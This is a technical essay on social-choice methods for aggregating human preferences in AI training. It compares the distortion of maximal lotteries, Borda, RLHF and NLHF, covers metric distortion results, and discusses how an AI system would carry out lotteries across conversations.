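win rate of x over y − 1/2 ≤ β × [U(x)/4 − ℓ × U(y)]

where ℓ is the average slope of the Bradley–Terry curve between no gap and the largest possible gap, divided by β. At β = 5, ℓ is about 0.099. The number 1/4 is the curve's steepest slope, also divided by β. A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against every option, including the best one. If x is a draw from the lottery and y is the best option, the left-hand side is therefore at least zero on average. This means the best option's utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the lottery's expected utility, which is 2.53 times at β = 5.

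Deterministic rules come fairly close. The Borda winner may lose to the best option in a direct comparison, so Gölz and colleagues had to apply the inequality twice, and their limit for Borda is the square of the lottery's. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* contains a more careful argument, which shows that Borda and Copeland never have more than twice the lottery's distortion. The square is the smaller of the two limits when β is low:

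| β | Maximal lottery | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 10.00 |

These figures hold for any number of options, if there are enough comparisons to make sampling error negligible. For large β, the lottery really does halve the worst-case distortion, since both Borda and Copeland have a distortion of about β on some examples, compared with β/2 for the lottery. The gain is much smaller when annotators are very inconsistent. At β = 1, replacing Borda with a maximal lottery raises the guaranteed share of the best achievable utility from 85% to 92%.

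A better deterministic rule might close some of the gap. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* also proves that, for large β, no deterministic rule can have a distortion much below 5β/8 if it uses only pairwise vote shares rounded to a fixed precision, such as whole percentage points. A lottery has a proven advantage of at least 25% over these rules. For deterministic rules in general, nobody has proved a higher minimum distortion than the one for lotteries, so one of them might do just as well as a lottery.

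The maximal lottery isn't the best lottery when there are only a few options. With two options it follows the majority, which gives a distortion of 2.53 at β = 5. Selecting the majority's option with a probability of 0.62 would lower this to about 1.6. If the majority's option is better, the lottery selects it 62% of the time and so achieves at least 62% of the best achievable utility. If the minority's option is better, the majority's is still worth at least 39% as much, so the lottery achieves at least 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.39, which is again about 62%. In practice, the probability of selecting the majority's option should rise as the vote becomes more lopsided, since otherwise people would often miss out on a response that nearly everyone prefers. Even then, this lottery would sometimes give people the less popular response after a close vote, which a maximal lottery never does with two options.

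Some lotteries perform very badly in this model. One is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and selects that person's first choice. Suppose there are 100 options and 99 equally large groups, each with a different favourite that nobody else values at all. Everyone values their own favourite at 1 and the remaining option at 0.9. If people's choices follow their utilities closely, random dictatorship almost always selects some group's favourite, which has an average utility of only 1/99, while the remaining option provides about 89 times as much. In general, the distortion of random dictatorship is of order m, the number of options, because the rule ignores everything below first place. This is far above the distortion of Borda or Copeland.

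Plurality also has high distortion on noisy comparisons, at least about 49 with 100 options and β = 5, although its distortion on exact rankings grows no faster than that of the best deterministic rule. Many similar good responses can split the first-place votes, letting a response with little support win. Borda has unbounded distortion on exact rankings, but on noisy comparisons it is within a factor of two of the best lottery. A company choosing an aggregation rule therefore needs to know whether its data look more like exact rankings or noisy comparisons, which may matter more than whether the rule randomises.

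The gap between lotteries and fixed choices narrows because of the noise. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, keep exact rankings but add an assumption common in AI training, that a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its d features. Every deterministic rule then has distortion of at least order d², while the best lottery has distortion of order √d. These are the unit-sum results with d in place of m, so if annotators' rankings were exact, a lottery could still have a very large advantage.

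### When the model must stay close to its starting point

Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β when the model must stay close to the reference model, the version that developers start with. NLHF keeps the same guarantee as before, measured against the best policy that the restriction allows.

Their example involves three responses. With β = 5, the numbers could be as follows:

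| | Utility for a | Utility for b | Utility for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

The best response is c, but the reference model almost never produces it, and the restriction prevents training from changing that. The developer can only decide how to divide the probability between a and b. Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the training data involve c. The scores of a and b then depend on how well each does against c, and b beats c 3.6% of the time while a does so 3.2% of the time. RLHF therefore gives b the higher score and moves almost all the probability to it, although a provides more than six times as much utility. At β = 10, a similar example gives a ratio of 500.

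NLHF avoids this mistake because the opposing policy in its game must also stay close to the reference model. The game then reduces to a against b, and people prefer a to b about 71% of the time.

This gain comes from what NLHF trains the model to do, not from randomising. RLHF also produces a random policy, in which the probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by an exponential function of its score. In this example, NLHF does better by giving one response nearly all the probability. A developer could switch from RLHF to NLHF to avoid such losses without intending to treat users differently.

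The example also requires the training comparisons to include responses that the reference model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues do not settle how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the reference model's own responses, so the exponential loss may be less of a risk for developers who collect their data that way.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that, in controlled experiments with language models, their approach followed majority preferences, handled cycles and resisted the influence of irrelevant options better than standard RLHF did. This is evidence that training can reproduce the main properties of a maximal lottery. But those properties don't measure total utility, and the colour example shows that following the majority can reduce it.

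### If preferences are distances

In the metric setting, where costs are distances, distortion is the expected cost of the selected option divided by the lowest possible cost. A distortion of 3 means the expected cost can be up to three times the lowest possible cost, which isn't the same as losing two-thirds of the achievable benefit.

Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, illustrates the advantage of randomising with two people who disagree about two options, a and b. One person might be at a and the other halfway between a and b. If the options are one unit apart, the average distance from the two people is 1/4 for a and 3/4 for b. In the mirror image, these distances are swapped. A fixed choice can therefore be three times as far from people on average as the alternative, while a coin toss gives an expected average distance of 1/2 in both cases, which is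 twice the minimum.

The number of options matters much less here because distances limit how wrong a majority can be. Suppose a and b are a distance d apart, and at least half the people prefer a. Each of those people is at least d/2 from b, so the average distance from everyone to b is at least d/4. The people who prefer b are each at most d farther from a than from b, so the average distance to a exceeds the average distance to b by at most d/2. The average distance to a is therefore at most three times the average distance to b. Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that some deterministic rule achieves a distortion of 3 for any number of options, and no deterministic rule can do better.

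Lotteries took longer to improve on this. Random dictatorship has a distortion of 3 − 2/n with n people, which is barely below 3 in a large group. In 2024, Charikar, Ramakrishnan, Wang and Wu achieved 2.753 by combining two lotteries. One is a maximal lottery, which has a distortion of 3 on its own. The other, RaDiUS, picks a random person's favourite from a shortlist that excludes options that do poorly in pairwise votes. RaDiUS does best in the cases where the maximal lottery does worst, so a mixture has a lower worst-case distortion than either lottery alone.

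Several improvements followed in August and September 2026:

| Rule | Metric distortion |
|---|---|
| Best deterministic rule | 3 |
| Maximal lottery mixed with RaDiUS (2024) | 2.753 |
| Maximal lottery mixed with Integrated Veto (2026) | 2.5 |
| Random-size stable lottery (2026) | 2.1441 |
| g-stable lottery (2026) | 2.1248 |
| Lower limit for any lottery | 2.1126 |

Frank (2026), in *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem*, and Ye (2026), in *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion*, independently found the rule with a distortion of 2.5. The rule uses either a maximal lottery or a procedure that Frank calls Integrated Veto, with equal probability. In Integrated Veto, every option starts with points equal to its share of first choices. Everyone then steadily removes points from their least favourite option that still has points, until no points remain.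 Each option's probability of being selected is proportional to the average number of points it held during the process. If 60% of people prefer a to b, Integrated Veto selects b with probability 0.27, so the full rule selects b with probability 0.13.

Frank's proof shows why the mixture works. For any group of options, q measures how far the group is from containing an option that everyone prefers to every option outside the group. If there is such an option, q is 0, and if nobody ranks any option in the group above all the outside options, q is 1. The proof penalises a lottery for giving probability to outside options that people rank below the whole group. If the penalty never exceeds λq, the distortion is at most 1 + 2λ.

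The penalty is at most q² for Integrated Veto and at most the smaller of q and 1/2 for a maximal lottery. Used alone, each rule requires λ = 1, which gives a guarantee of only 3. Integrated Veto comes close to requiring λ = 1 only when q is near 1, where the maximal lottery's penalty is at most about half of q. When q is 1/2 or less, Integrated Veto's penalty is at most half of q. The average of the two penalties is therefore never more than three-quarters of q, which gives a guarantee of 1 + 2 × 3/4 = 2.5.

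The latest rules need no mixture. They adapt the stable lotteries that Ebadian and colleagues used for unit-sum utilities to a game in which one player makes k independent draws from a lottery and the other names a single challenger. A random person then picks their favourite from all k + 1 options. With k = 1, this is the game behind maximal lotteries. Shah makes k random, with values of 1, 2, 9 or 10. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) allows a wider range of games and reaches a distortion of 2.1248, down from 2.13713 in an earlier version. The possible remaining improvement is only about 0.012.

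These are recent preprints, and their proofs depend partly on AI. Shah obtained his proofs with GPT-5.6 Sol and checked them himself. Cai and colleagues attribute the main ideas of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and used a program to verify some of the conditions. The proof of the 2.5 result is only a few pages long, so it is easier to check, and that result already shows a clear advantage over any fixed choice.

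A company that collects only pairwise comparisons would get less from these rules. According to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026), the best possible distortion for a lottery is 3 if the rule sees only the share of people who prefer each option to each other one. If it sees only which option has the majority in each pair, the best possible figure is 4. Maximal lotteries belong to the group limited to 3, so NLHF's strong guarantee under the Bradley–Terry model has no counterpart here. (With full rankings, even a draw from a short list can get below 3.)

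Asking annotators to choose the best of three responses instead of the better of two would help. Cai and colleagues show that a stable lottery with k = 2 has a distortion of 7/3, or about 2.33, using only how often people pick each option as the best of three. No rule that uses only information about triples can achieve a lower distortion. OpenAI's participants ranked four responses at a time, which provides this information, but developers discard some of it when they convert such rankings into separate pairs and keep only the totals.

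The metric results assume exact rankings, and noise could undo some of the gain. Plurality Veto, a deterministic rule similar to Integrated Veto, achieves the optimal metric distortion of 3 when rankings are exact. But under noisy voting, Plurality Veto's distortion can grow with the number of options, according to earlier work by Goyal and Sarmasarkar cited in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*. Integrated Veto also relies on first choices and least-liked options, so it may have the same problem.

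It is also doubtful whether distances describe how people react to an AI system's answers. Gölz and colleagues point out that under the metric assumption, if one person likes both x and y, anyone else who likes x must like y fairly well too. But one person might value a balanced survey of basic income and also enjoy a blunt verdict, while another values the survey because it avoids a verdict. The metric assumption rules out strong disagreement of this kind, but a company setting a default for contested questions should expect it.

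## Does the advantage survive outside the worst case?

The guarantees for lotteries hold against the most damaging utilities that fit people's reports. The main technical objection to randomising is that a company may have some idea of how strongly people feel, and if it expresses that as probabilities, some fixed choice does at least as well as any lottery.

### For every belief, a fixed choice that does as well

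Suppose the company assigns a probability to every possible set of hidden utilities, and let W(x) be the expected social welfare of option x under those probabilities. A lottery that selects x with probability p(x) then has expected welfare

sum over x of p(x) × W(x) ≤ max over x of W(x)

The left-hand side is a weighted average of the options' values, so it can't exceed the largest of those values. Always selecting the option with the highest W(x) is therefore at least as good as any lottery.

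Return to the even split between a balanced survey, a, and a clear verdict, b, and suppose the company thinks there is a 60% chance that the supporters of b care more:

| Social welfare for 100 people | Supporters of b care more (60%) | Supporters of a care more (40%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always select a | 25 | 75 | 45 |
| Always select b | 75 | 25 | 55 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

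A lottery that selects b with probability p yields 45 + 10p, so the company should raise p all the way to 1.

*The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) proves the same result for the average of a rule's welfare divided by the best achievable welfare. Distortion is usually defined as the inverse, the best achievable welfare divided by the rule's welfare. By that measure the coin seems to win, with an average ratio of 1.5, compared with 1.8 for always selecting b.

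This advantage arises because the formula averages over the coin toss before it divides. If we believe both cases are equally likely, a fixed choice and a coin toss each give the group 25 half the time and 75 half the time, but the average ratio is 2 for the fixed choice and 1.5 for the coin toss. Gonczarowski and colleagues avoid this ratio partly because it can make a lottery look arbitrarily better than a fixed choice with the same distribution of outcomes.

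### What the average-case studies found

A company may not need detailed beliefs to find a good fixed choice. Gonczarowski and colleagues assume that each person's utility for each option is an independent draw from the same unknown distribution. With two options, the majority's choice then has the higher expected welfare, whatever the distribution, because each supporter of an option contributes the average of the higher of two draws and each opponent contributes the average of the lower. The lotteries with the lowest worst-case distortion sometimes select the minority's option, which lowers average welfare under these assumptions.

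With more than two options, the ideal number of points for each position depends on the distribution of utilities. Gonczarowski and colleagues propose binomial voting, a deterministic scoring rule that doesn't require knowing the distribution. If there are m options, the one in position k of someone's ranking gets points in proportion to the probability that at least k of m fair coin tosses come up heads. This is also the probability that the person's utility for that option is above the distribution's median, since each of their m utilities has an even chance of being above it. With four options, the points are 15, 11, 5 and 1.

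If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and have median ν, binomial voting guarantees at least ν/2 of the best expected welfare that any rule could achieve from the same rankings. For a median of 1/2, that is only a quarter, but the fraction doesn't shrink as the number of options grows.

*Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) extends the analysis beyond total utility to a family of welfare measures. The family includes the average, the geometric mean, which falls sharply if anyone gets very little, and, at one extreme, the utility of the worst-off person alone. For each measure short of the extremes, Armstrong and Mattei prove that as the number of people grows, some deterministic scoring rule does best on average among all rules, including lotteries.

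Changing the measure does not rescue the lottery because Armstrong and Mattei apply each measure to the outcome of the draw. The lottery's value is then still a weighted average of the options' values. (A measure that gave credit for equal chances before the draw could favour a lottery, but that credit would need a justification from fairness.)

They also ran simulations with 100 people and 20 options. Each rule was scored on a scale from 0 (picking an option at random) to 1 (always finding the best one). Randomised scoring rules did much worse than deterministic ones under every distribution they tried. If people's utilities are independent, the best randomised scoring rule is random dictatorship, which has very high worst-case distortion on noisy comparisons. A company that picks its lottery by average performance may therefore get little protection in bad cases.

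But assuming independence nearly rules out the situation that lotteries guard against. Suppose 100 people split evenly between a and b, and their utilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Strong and weak preferences then average out on each side. Each option is worth about 50 in total, and the difference between them is typically only two or three units. A result like 25 against 75, where one side cares much more than the other, would almost never occur. Both papers acknowledge that real preferences are not independent. The linearity argument holds for any belief, including the belief that one whole side cares more, but the company must then say which side it expects to care more.

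The argument also assumes that people report their preferences honestly. Armstrong and Mattei note that randomised scoring rules, unlike deterministic ones, are strategyproof. If a deterministic rule leads people to misreport their preferences, its good average performance on honest rankings may not hold in practice.

### When people dispute the belief

For any given belief, some fixed choice does at least as well as a lottery, but there may be no single fixed choice that does well under every belief. Suppose the company can't defend an estimate of exactly 60% for the chance that b's supporters care more, and reasonable estimates run from 40% to 70%. Always selecting b then yields as little as 45, and always selecting a as little as 40, while the coin yields 50 throughout the range. If the estimates ran from 55% to 70%, selecting b would yield at least 52.5, so the coin would be worse throughout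 the range. In this example, the coin gives the better guarantee only if 50% is among the reasonable estimates.

More is at stake with many options. Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that for any share of the best expected welfare, however small, there are rankings and two distributions for which no option secures that share under both. To see how this can happen, take 100 options and 9,900 people, all of whom rank the same option, y, second. Each of the other 99 options is the first choice of 100 people and appears equally often in every remaining position. Compare two beliefs about utilities:

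- If each utility is 1 with a probability of one in a million, and otherwise 0, hardly anyone values more than one option. First places then matter far more than second places, and y is worth less than 1% as much as any other option.
- If each utility is 1 with a probability of 5%, and otherwise 0, about 96% of people value at least two options. The average utility of y is then 0.96, compared with 0.04 for every other option.

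Every fixed choice therefore achieves less than 5% of the best expected welfare under one of these beliefs. A lottery that picks y half the time and some other option half the time achieves at least 50% under both.

Gonczarowski and colleagues show that the best rule for one distribution can do arbitrarily badly if the true distribution differs from it only slightly. Borda, however, is the best rule for the uniform distribution and stays almost optimal for all distributions close enough to it.

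A critic could assign probabilities to the competing beliefs and combine them into one, and the linearity argument would then apply again. The lottery's defender therefore needs a reason not to combine them, and on contested political questions there often is one. If the company adopted the 60% figure, it would be deciding that people who want a verdict on basic income probably care more than people who want a survey, and the second group could reasonably ask the company for evidence. Tossing a coin doesn't require that judgement, although it still requires a common scale for everyone's utilities. If the 60% figure is right, tossing the coin loses five of the 55 units of expected welfare.

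Gonczarowski and colleagues think a guarantee against every possible set of utilities is more than a policy maker needs. They imagine one who fears bad press. A newspaper could report that a rule was likely to do badly given the published votes, but it could never report the true utilities, because nobody knows them. This is a good reason for someone worried about headlines to settle for an average-case guarantee, but a weaker one for a company that cares about its users' welfare, because people who feel strongly lose just as much when nobody can measure their loss.

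### After the coin has landed

The coin's worst ratio of 1.5 applies only before the toss. Once the coin has landed on a, the worst ratio is 3 again, as if the company had chosen a without a toss.

When the vote is lopsided, the draw can expose the group to a larger loss than a fixed choice would. If a share s of people prefer the selected option, it may be worth as little as s/2 per person on average while the other is worth 1 − s/2, which is (2 − s)/s times as much. In a 60–40 vote, this worst-case ratio is about 2.3 for the majority's option and 4 for the minority's. In a 90–10 vote, it is 19 if the lottery selects the minority's option. With many options, a rule that includes a uniform draw may select something that nobody values, whereas plurality's ratio never exceeds m², where m is the number of options.

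Economists have long debated whether randomising protects people from unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people avoid betting on either colour, though they would accept the same bet on an urn they knew to be half red. Howard Raiffa replied that year that they could toss a coin to choose the colour, which gives an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The company's coin works the same way, but the unknown is which side cares more.

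Jürgen Eichberger and David Kelsey argued in 1996 that this benefit depends on how one models the coin. The coin helps if a cautious person averages over the toss for each possible urn and then looks at the worst urn. If the person instead treats the toss and the urn as a single uncertainty, the coin gives no advantage in one standard model of caution about unknown odds. Peter Klibanoff replied in 2001 that this model can't properly represent a coin that is independent of the urn. In another standard model, in which a person judges each choice by the worst of several probability distributions, an independent coin can still help. But in an experiment that Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler published in 2011, people who avoided unknown odds were no keener than others to randomise, and some disliked it.

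Users' preferences exist before an AI system makes its draw, and the draw doesn't change them. It is therefore reasonable to average over the toss for each possible set of utilities, as Raiffa's argument requires. But the protection belongs to the procedure and disappears once the result is known. A company that looked only at the worst case would then want to toss again, since keeping a guarantees only 25 while a new toss guarantees an expected 50. It would want the same after the next toss, and so would never act. To use a lottery at all, the company must commit itself to the first result, even though that result has no better guarantee than a fixed choice. (Many separate draws can bring the average outcome close to the expected one, but a single draw can't.)

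### Limiting the spread of outcomes

A company could instead look for a lottery that rarely produces very bad outcomes. In the metric setting, researchers measure this with squared distortion, which is the expected square of the selected option's cost divided by the square of the lowest possible cost. Squaring gives extra weight to high costs.

Suppose 99 people are at option a, one person is at option b, and the options are one unit apart. The total distance from people to the chosen option is 1 for a and 99 for b. Random dictatorship picks b 1% of the time. Its expected total distance is 1.98, less than twice the minimum, but the expected square of that total is 99 times the smallest possible value.

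Fain and colleagues proposed the Random Referee rule in 2019 to avoid such results. Two randomly chosen people each name their favourite option, and a third, the referee, chooses between the two options. If the three are different people, the rule never selects b in this example, because even if the lone supporter of b proposes it, the referee prefers a. Anshelevich and colleagues report that Random Referee's squared distortion stays below a fixed constant. The referee's comparison is essential, because if a rule asks only for each person's top few options, its squared distortion grows at least in proportion to the number of options.

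A limit on squared distortion makes large losses rare. If squared distortion is at most S, the chance that the cost exceeds t times the minimum is at most S/t², whereas an ordinary distortion of D only limits this chance to D/t. In the metric version of the two-option example, where people are evenly split, the coin still gives three times the lowest cost half the time and the lowest cost otherwise, so its squared distortion is 5, compared with 9 for a fixed choice.

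When the company works with utilities instead of distances, it could exclude from the lottery any option whose worst ratio would be too high if drawn. With two options, excluding any option with less than 40% support limits that ratio to 4. The system would then draw lots only after fairly close votes, where the two options have similar worst ratios anyway.

### Asking for more information

A lottery spreads the risk of a wrong choice, but the company still doesn't know who cares more. Asking people can raise expected welfare as well as improve the guarantee. In the basic-income example, a company that knew which side cared more would achieve 75 in either case, instead of the coin's 50. If a survey identified that side only 70% of the time, whichever side it was, following the survey would still yield an expected 60, which is also more than the 55 from always selecting b under the 60% belief.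 The linearity argument doesn't rule out this gain, because the choice now depends on new information about people's utilities.

Anshelevich and colleagues describe what a deterministic rule can achieve if it has everyone's ranking and can also ask each person for some of their utilities as numbers:

| Utilities asked of each person | Distortion with m options |
|---|---|
| None | order m² |
| One | order m |
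| About log m | order √m |
| About log² m | constant |

The result without questions assumes unit-sum utilities, but the others need no normalisation. With about log m questions per person, a deterministic rule can therefore achieve distortion of the same order as the best lottery that uses rankings alone. Ebadian and colleagues add that the constant bound doesn't require people to state exact numbers. It is enough for them to answer about log² m questions on whether they value one option at least a certain number of times as much as another.

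These figures leave out constant factors, and log² m is not always small. With 100 options and base-2 logarithms, it is about 44, so the questions would cover nearly half the list even before counting the constant. With four candidate responses, the company could simply ask for all four utilities.

Information about strength also helps in the metric setting. Suppose the rule's input includes how many times farther each person is from one option than from another. A deterministic rule can then achieve a distortion of 2 with any number of options, and about 1.41 with only two. No lottery that uses rankings alone can guarantee a distortion below about 2.11 in general, so the deterministic rule has a better guarantee than any such lottery.

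In pairwise comparisons, asking each annotator just one more question can distinguish general indifference from a strong, even split. The two look the same when each annotator answers once, but if annotators judged the same pair twice, indifferent people would often contradict themselves. Annotators might remember their first answer, so the company would need different pairs that test similar preferences.

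Halpern and colleagues report that when people's utilities are weighted sums of a response's features, two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild further conditions, to identify the full distribution of preferences. A company could then maximise total utility or any other measure of welfare. This need not cost much more, since the company could ask half as many annotators two questions each, as long as it recorded which answers came from the same person. The time annotators take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel, and the company can record it without asking anything extra.

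The choice between asking people for more information and randomising depends partly on how often the question comes up. For a default that will shape very many answers about basic income, a survey is clearly worth the expense, and it need not include everyone. With a random sample of 400 people, the standard error of the estimated difference in average utility between a and b is at most 0.05, while the true difference in the example is 0.5. But a company can't run such a survey for every prompt a model might receive.

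It also depends on whether people would answer honestly. If users know that stronger feelings count for more, supporters of a and b can all claim a utility of 1 for their favourite and 0 for the other, which brings back the original tie. Anshelevich and colleagues report that, when utilities are normalised, the best truthful rules essentially use only rankings, so asking strategic people for numbers gains little. A company should therefore ask for more than rankings when respondents have little reason to exaggerate, as may be true of paid annotators. The case for a lottery is stronger when respondents have a stake in the result and neither side can show that it cares more.

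## How would an AI system carry out the lottery across many interactions?

An AI system may answer the same contested question thousands of times, so a company that adopts a lottery must decide how often to draw. It could draw for each response, or use one draw for a whole conversation, all of one user's questions, or every answer the system gives that day. With fewer draws, users will find the system more consistent, but the results will match the lottery's probabilities less closely.

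### How much one draw should cover

Suppose the lottery is equally likely to select a balanced survey of the arguments about basic income or a clear verdict on it. If the system draws again for each response, it might tell a user that basic income would help the economy, then decline to take a side when the user asks how large the effect would be. People build on earlier answers, so each draw should apply to at least the whole conversation.

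The same user may still get a verdict on Monday and a survey on Tuesday. Drawing once per user prevents this, but a user who loses the draw always gets the less welcome kind of answer. If the system draws once a day for everyone, colleagues who ask the same question on the same day get the same kind of answer, though they may get a different kind the next day.

Drawing less often also makes the overall share of verdicts less predictable. If 100 users each hold 20 conversations of five responses, spread evenly over ten days, the system gives 10,000 responses, and the target is for half of them to be verdicts. The table gives the standard error of the actual share, which is roughly how far it typically differs from 50%. For n independent draws, each with probability p of a verdict, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

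| One draw for each | Number of draws | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Conversation | 2,000 | 1.1 |
| User | 100 | 5 |
| Day | 10 | 16 |

A company with a million equally active users could draw once per user and have a standard error of only 0.05 percentage points. With daily draws, the standard error would be 2.6 points after a full year, however many users there were, because a year provides only 365 draws.

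The system can draw separately for each user and topic, which keeps its answers on each topic consistent. A user who always prefers verdicts then has a 98% chance of getting them on at least six of 20 topics. If a single draw per user covered every topic, that user would have a 50% chance of never getting a verdict.

### What repetition adds

Suppose the system tosses a fair coin for each of 10,000 decisions, each affecting a group like the 100 people in the two-option example, whose total welfare is either 25 or 75. The side that cares more gets its preferred option in about 50% of the decisions, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. Average total welfare per decision is therefore about 50, with a roughly 95% chance of falling between 49.5 and 50.5.

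Repeating the coin toss largely answers the objection that a toss offers no protection once its result is known. After 10,000 tosses, always choosing the better option would very probably have given the groups at most about 1.52 times what they actually received, compared with up to three times after a single toss.

However, averaging across decisions does not compensate individuals, because someone who asks the system one question gets only one outcome, whatever happens in the other 9,999 cases.

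The calculation also assumes that every decision has equal stakes. If one decision matters as much as the other 9,999 together, half of the total stakes depend on one toss. The standard error, weighted by stakes, is then about 25 percentage points, the same as for four tosses with equal stakes.

A slight tendency for draws to come out alike can also cause large errors. If the correlation between any two draws is just 0.01, the standard error is still about 5 percentage points after a billion draws. A software fault could cause such a correlation, and so could a language model that keeps producing the same supposedly random numbers.

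Some decisions happen only once. If a city asks an AI system to choose the wording of a ballot question, the system runs the lottery once and the result applies to everyone.

When decisions repeat, the company can treat the lottery's probabilities as shares of time. In the earlier example of a majority cycle, the maximal lottery gave the survey a probability of 1/6, the verdict 1/2 and a short clarifying question 1/3. Over six days, the system could use the verdict on three days, the clarifying question on two and the survey on one. The shares then match the probabilities with no sampling error. But people who know the schedule can wait for the day that suits them, so the company might shuffle the order within each six-day round.

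Sharing time in this way assumes that a day of one option is worth the same whether or not the AI uses that option on other days, which isn't always true. An AI tutor that changed its teaching method every day might serve its pupils worse than one that stuck to any one of those methods.

### Whose utilities are at stake

When a response affects only the person who asked for it, the system can do better than any lottery by giving each user the response they prefer. In the two-option example, if the verdict's supporters care more, the 50 people who prefer the survey get 1/2 each and the 50 who prefer the verdict get 1 each, for a total of 75. The total is also 75 if the survey's supporters care more. The coin's expected total is 50 in both cases.

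The system no longer has to weigh one person's utility against another's, so it doesn't need to know how strongly people feel, which the reports don't show. If everyone gets their first choice, total utility is at least as high as it would be under any single option, and the distortion is 1.

The system has to know or guess what each user prefers, but even an unreliable guess can do better than the coin. If the guess is right 70% of the time for supporters of each option, the expected total is 60. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe methods that can estimate a new user's preferences from a handful of comparisons, because they describe every user by a few numbers, such as weights on common reasons for liking a response.

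The survey also reports the worry that personalising responses narrows the information people see and reinforces their existing views. If a system learned that a user dislikes arguments against basic income, it might stop mentioning them. A company could respond by personalising length and tone but not the balance of arguments. It would then need a common default for that balance, and people would still disagree about what it should be.

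The case for a lottery is strongest when a response affects people other than the user, or when the system can't find out what the user wants. An AI tutor teaching a whole class must explain a topic one way at a time, so it can't give every pupil their favourite explanation. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) studies a similar problem, in which people with different opinions want a joint statement that reflects them fairly. The system may not know what the user wants when a request arrives through another company's software, with no history and nobody to answer questions.

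### Training a model to follow the odds

Language models already involve random choice. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. In principle, developers can therefore build any lottery over responses into the model's own probabilities.

Blair and Larson show how an AI system can carry out the lottery exactly by choosing each token with the right probability. That probability is the lottery's total probability for all complete statements that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by its total for all statements that begin with the text so far.

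For example, suppose a lottery gives probability 1/6 to a survey that begins "It depends", 1/2 to a verdict that begins "It would", and 1/3 to a question that begins "What would". If we treat each word as a token, the first token should be "It" with probability 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. After "It", the next token should be "would" with probability 1/2 ÷ 2/3 = 3/4. The verdict then appears with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, as intended.

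The method needs a list of every statement the model might produce. Blair and Larson tested their lottery on an artificial example with three possible tokens at each of four steps, which allows only 81 statements. With 100 steps, there would be about 5 × 10^47, so in practice a company could use the method only with a short list of prepared responses. When a group wants a single statement, Blair and Larson drop the lottery and search for the statement that leaves the least satisfied member as satisfied as possible.

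Ordinary training does not produce the intended odds. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a case where 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model scores the first response slightly higher, and a language model trained only to maximise that score will produce it every time. This disregard of minority preferences is called preference collapse. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates the result and adds that it disproportionately affects groups underrepresented in the preference data.

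Xiao and colleagues show that RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the reference model doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. At one particular penalty strength, the trained model's odds between two responses equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds in people's preferences. If 70% of people prefer the verdict but the reference model's odds are 99 to 1 for the survey, the trained model will produce the survey rather than the verdict about 98% of the time. In experiments with two older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model's odds were often this lopsided. Differences in length may explain this, since a longer text usually has a much lower probability.

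Their remedy replaces the penalty with a term that rewards the model for spreading probability across responses. In theory, the trained model's odds between any two responses then match the reward model's, which would be 51 to 49 in the first example. The version they tested applies this term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model, to keep the trained model from producing nonsense. This version reduced a measure of the mismatch by only 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B.

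A lottery that perfectly matches people's preferences can still be a poor one. Suppose one of 100 responses beats each of the others by 80% to 20%, and the others all tie with each other. The matching lottery makes the best response four times as likely as each of the others, so it selects that response with a probability of only 4/103, or about 4%. A maximal lottery, which NLHF aims for, would always select it.

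### Drawing from several reward models

A company could also train several language models and draw one at random for each case. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a small ensemble of reward models and then fine-tuning a separate language model on each. The ensemble should be pairwise calibrated, which means, for example, that if 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score it higher.

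To build the ensemble, the researchers add reward models one at a time and fit each new one to the disagreement that the earlier ones miss. On all four datasets, two to four reward models matched annotators' vote shares better than any single one could, and the improvement tapered off at around six. The researchers also prove that the number of reward models needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the number of annotators.

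The company could then show users responses from all the language models, pick the model that best fits each user, or draw a model at random according to the weights. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues recommend random draws mainly for creative work and recommendations. On highly contested issues, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. That is a reasonable warning for a company considering a lottery for questions about basic income. But people who want a clear verdict object to neutral answers, and the researchers acknowledge that answers that seem neutral can contain hidden bias.

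Drawing a model by weight resembles random dictatorship, because each response comes from a model trained on a single reward model, even if the other reward models score that response very low. It is therefore as risky as random dictatorship when comparisons are noisy and there are many candidate responses.

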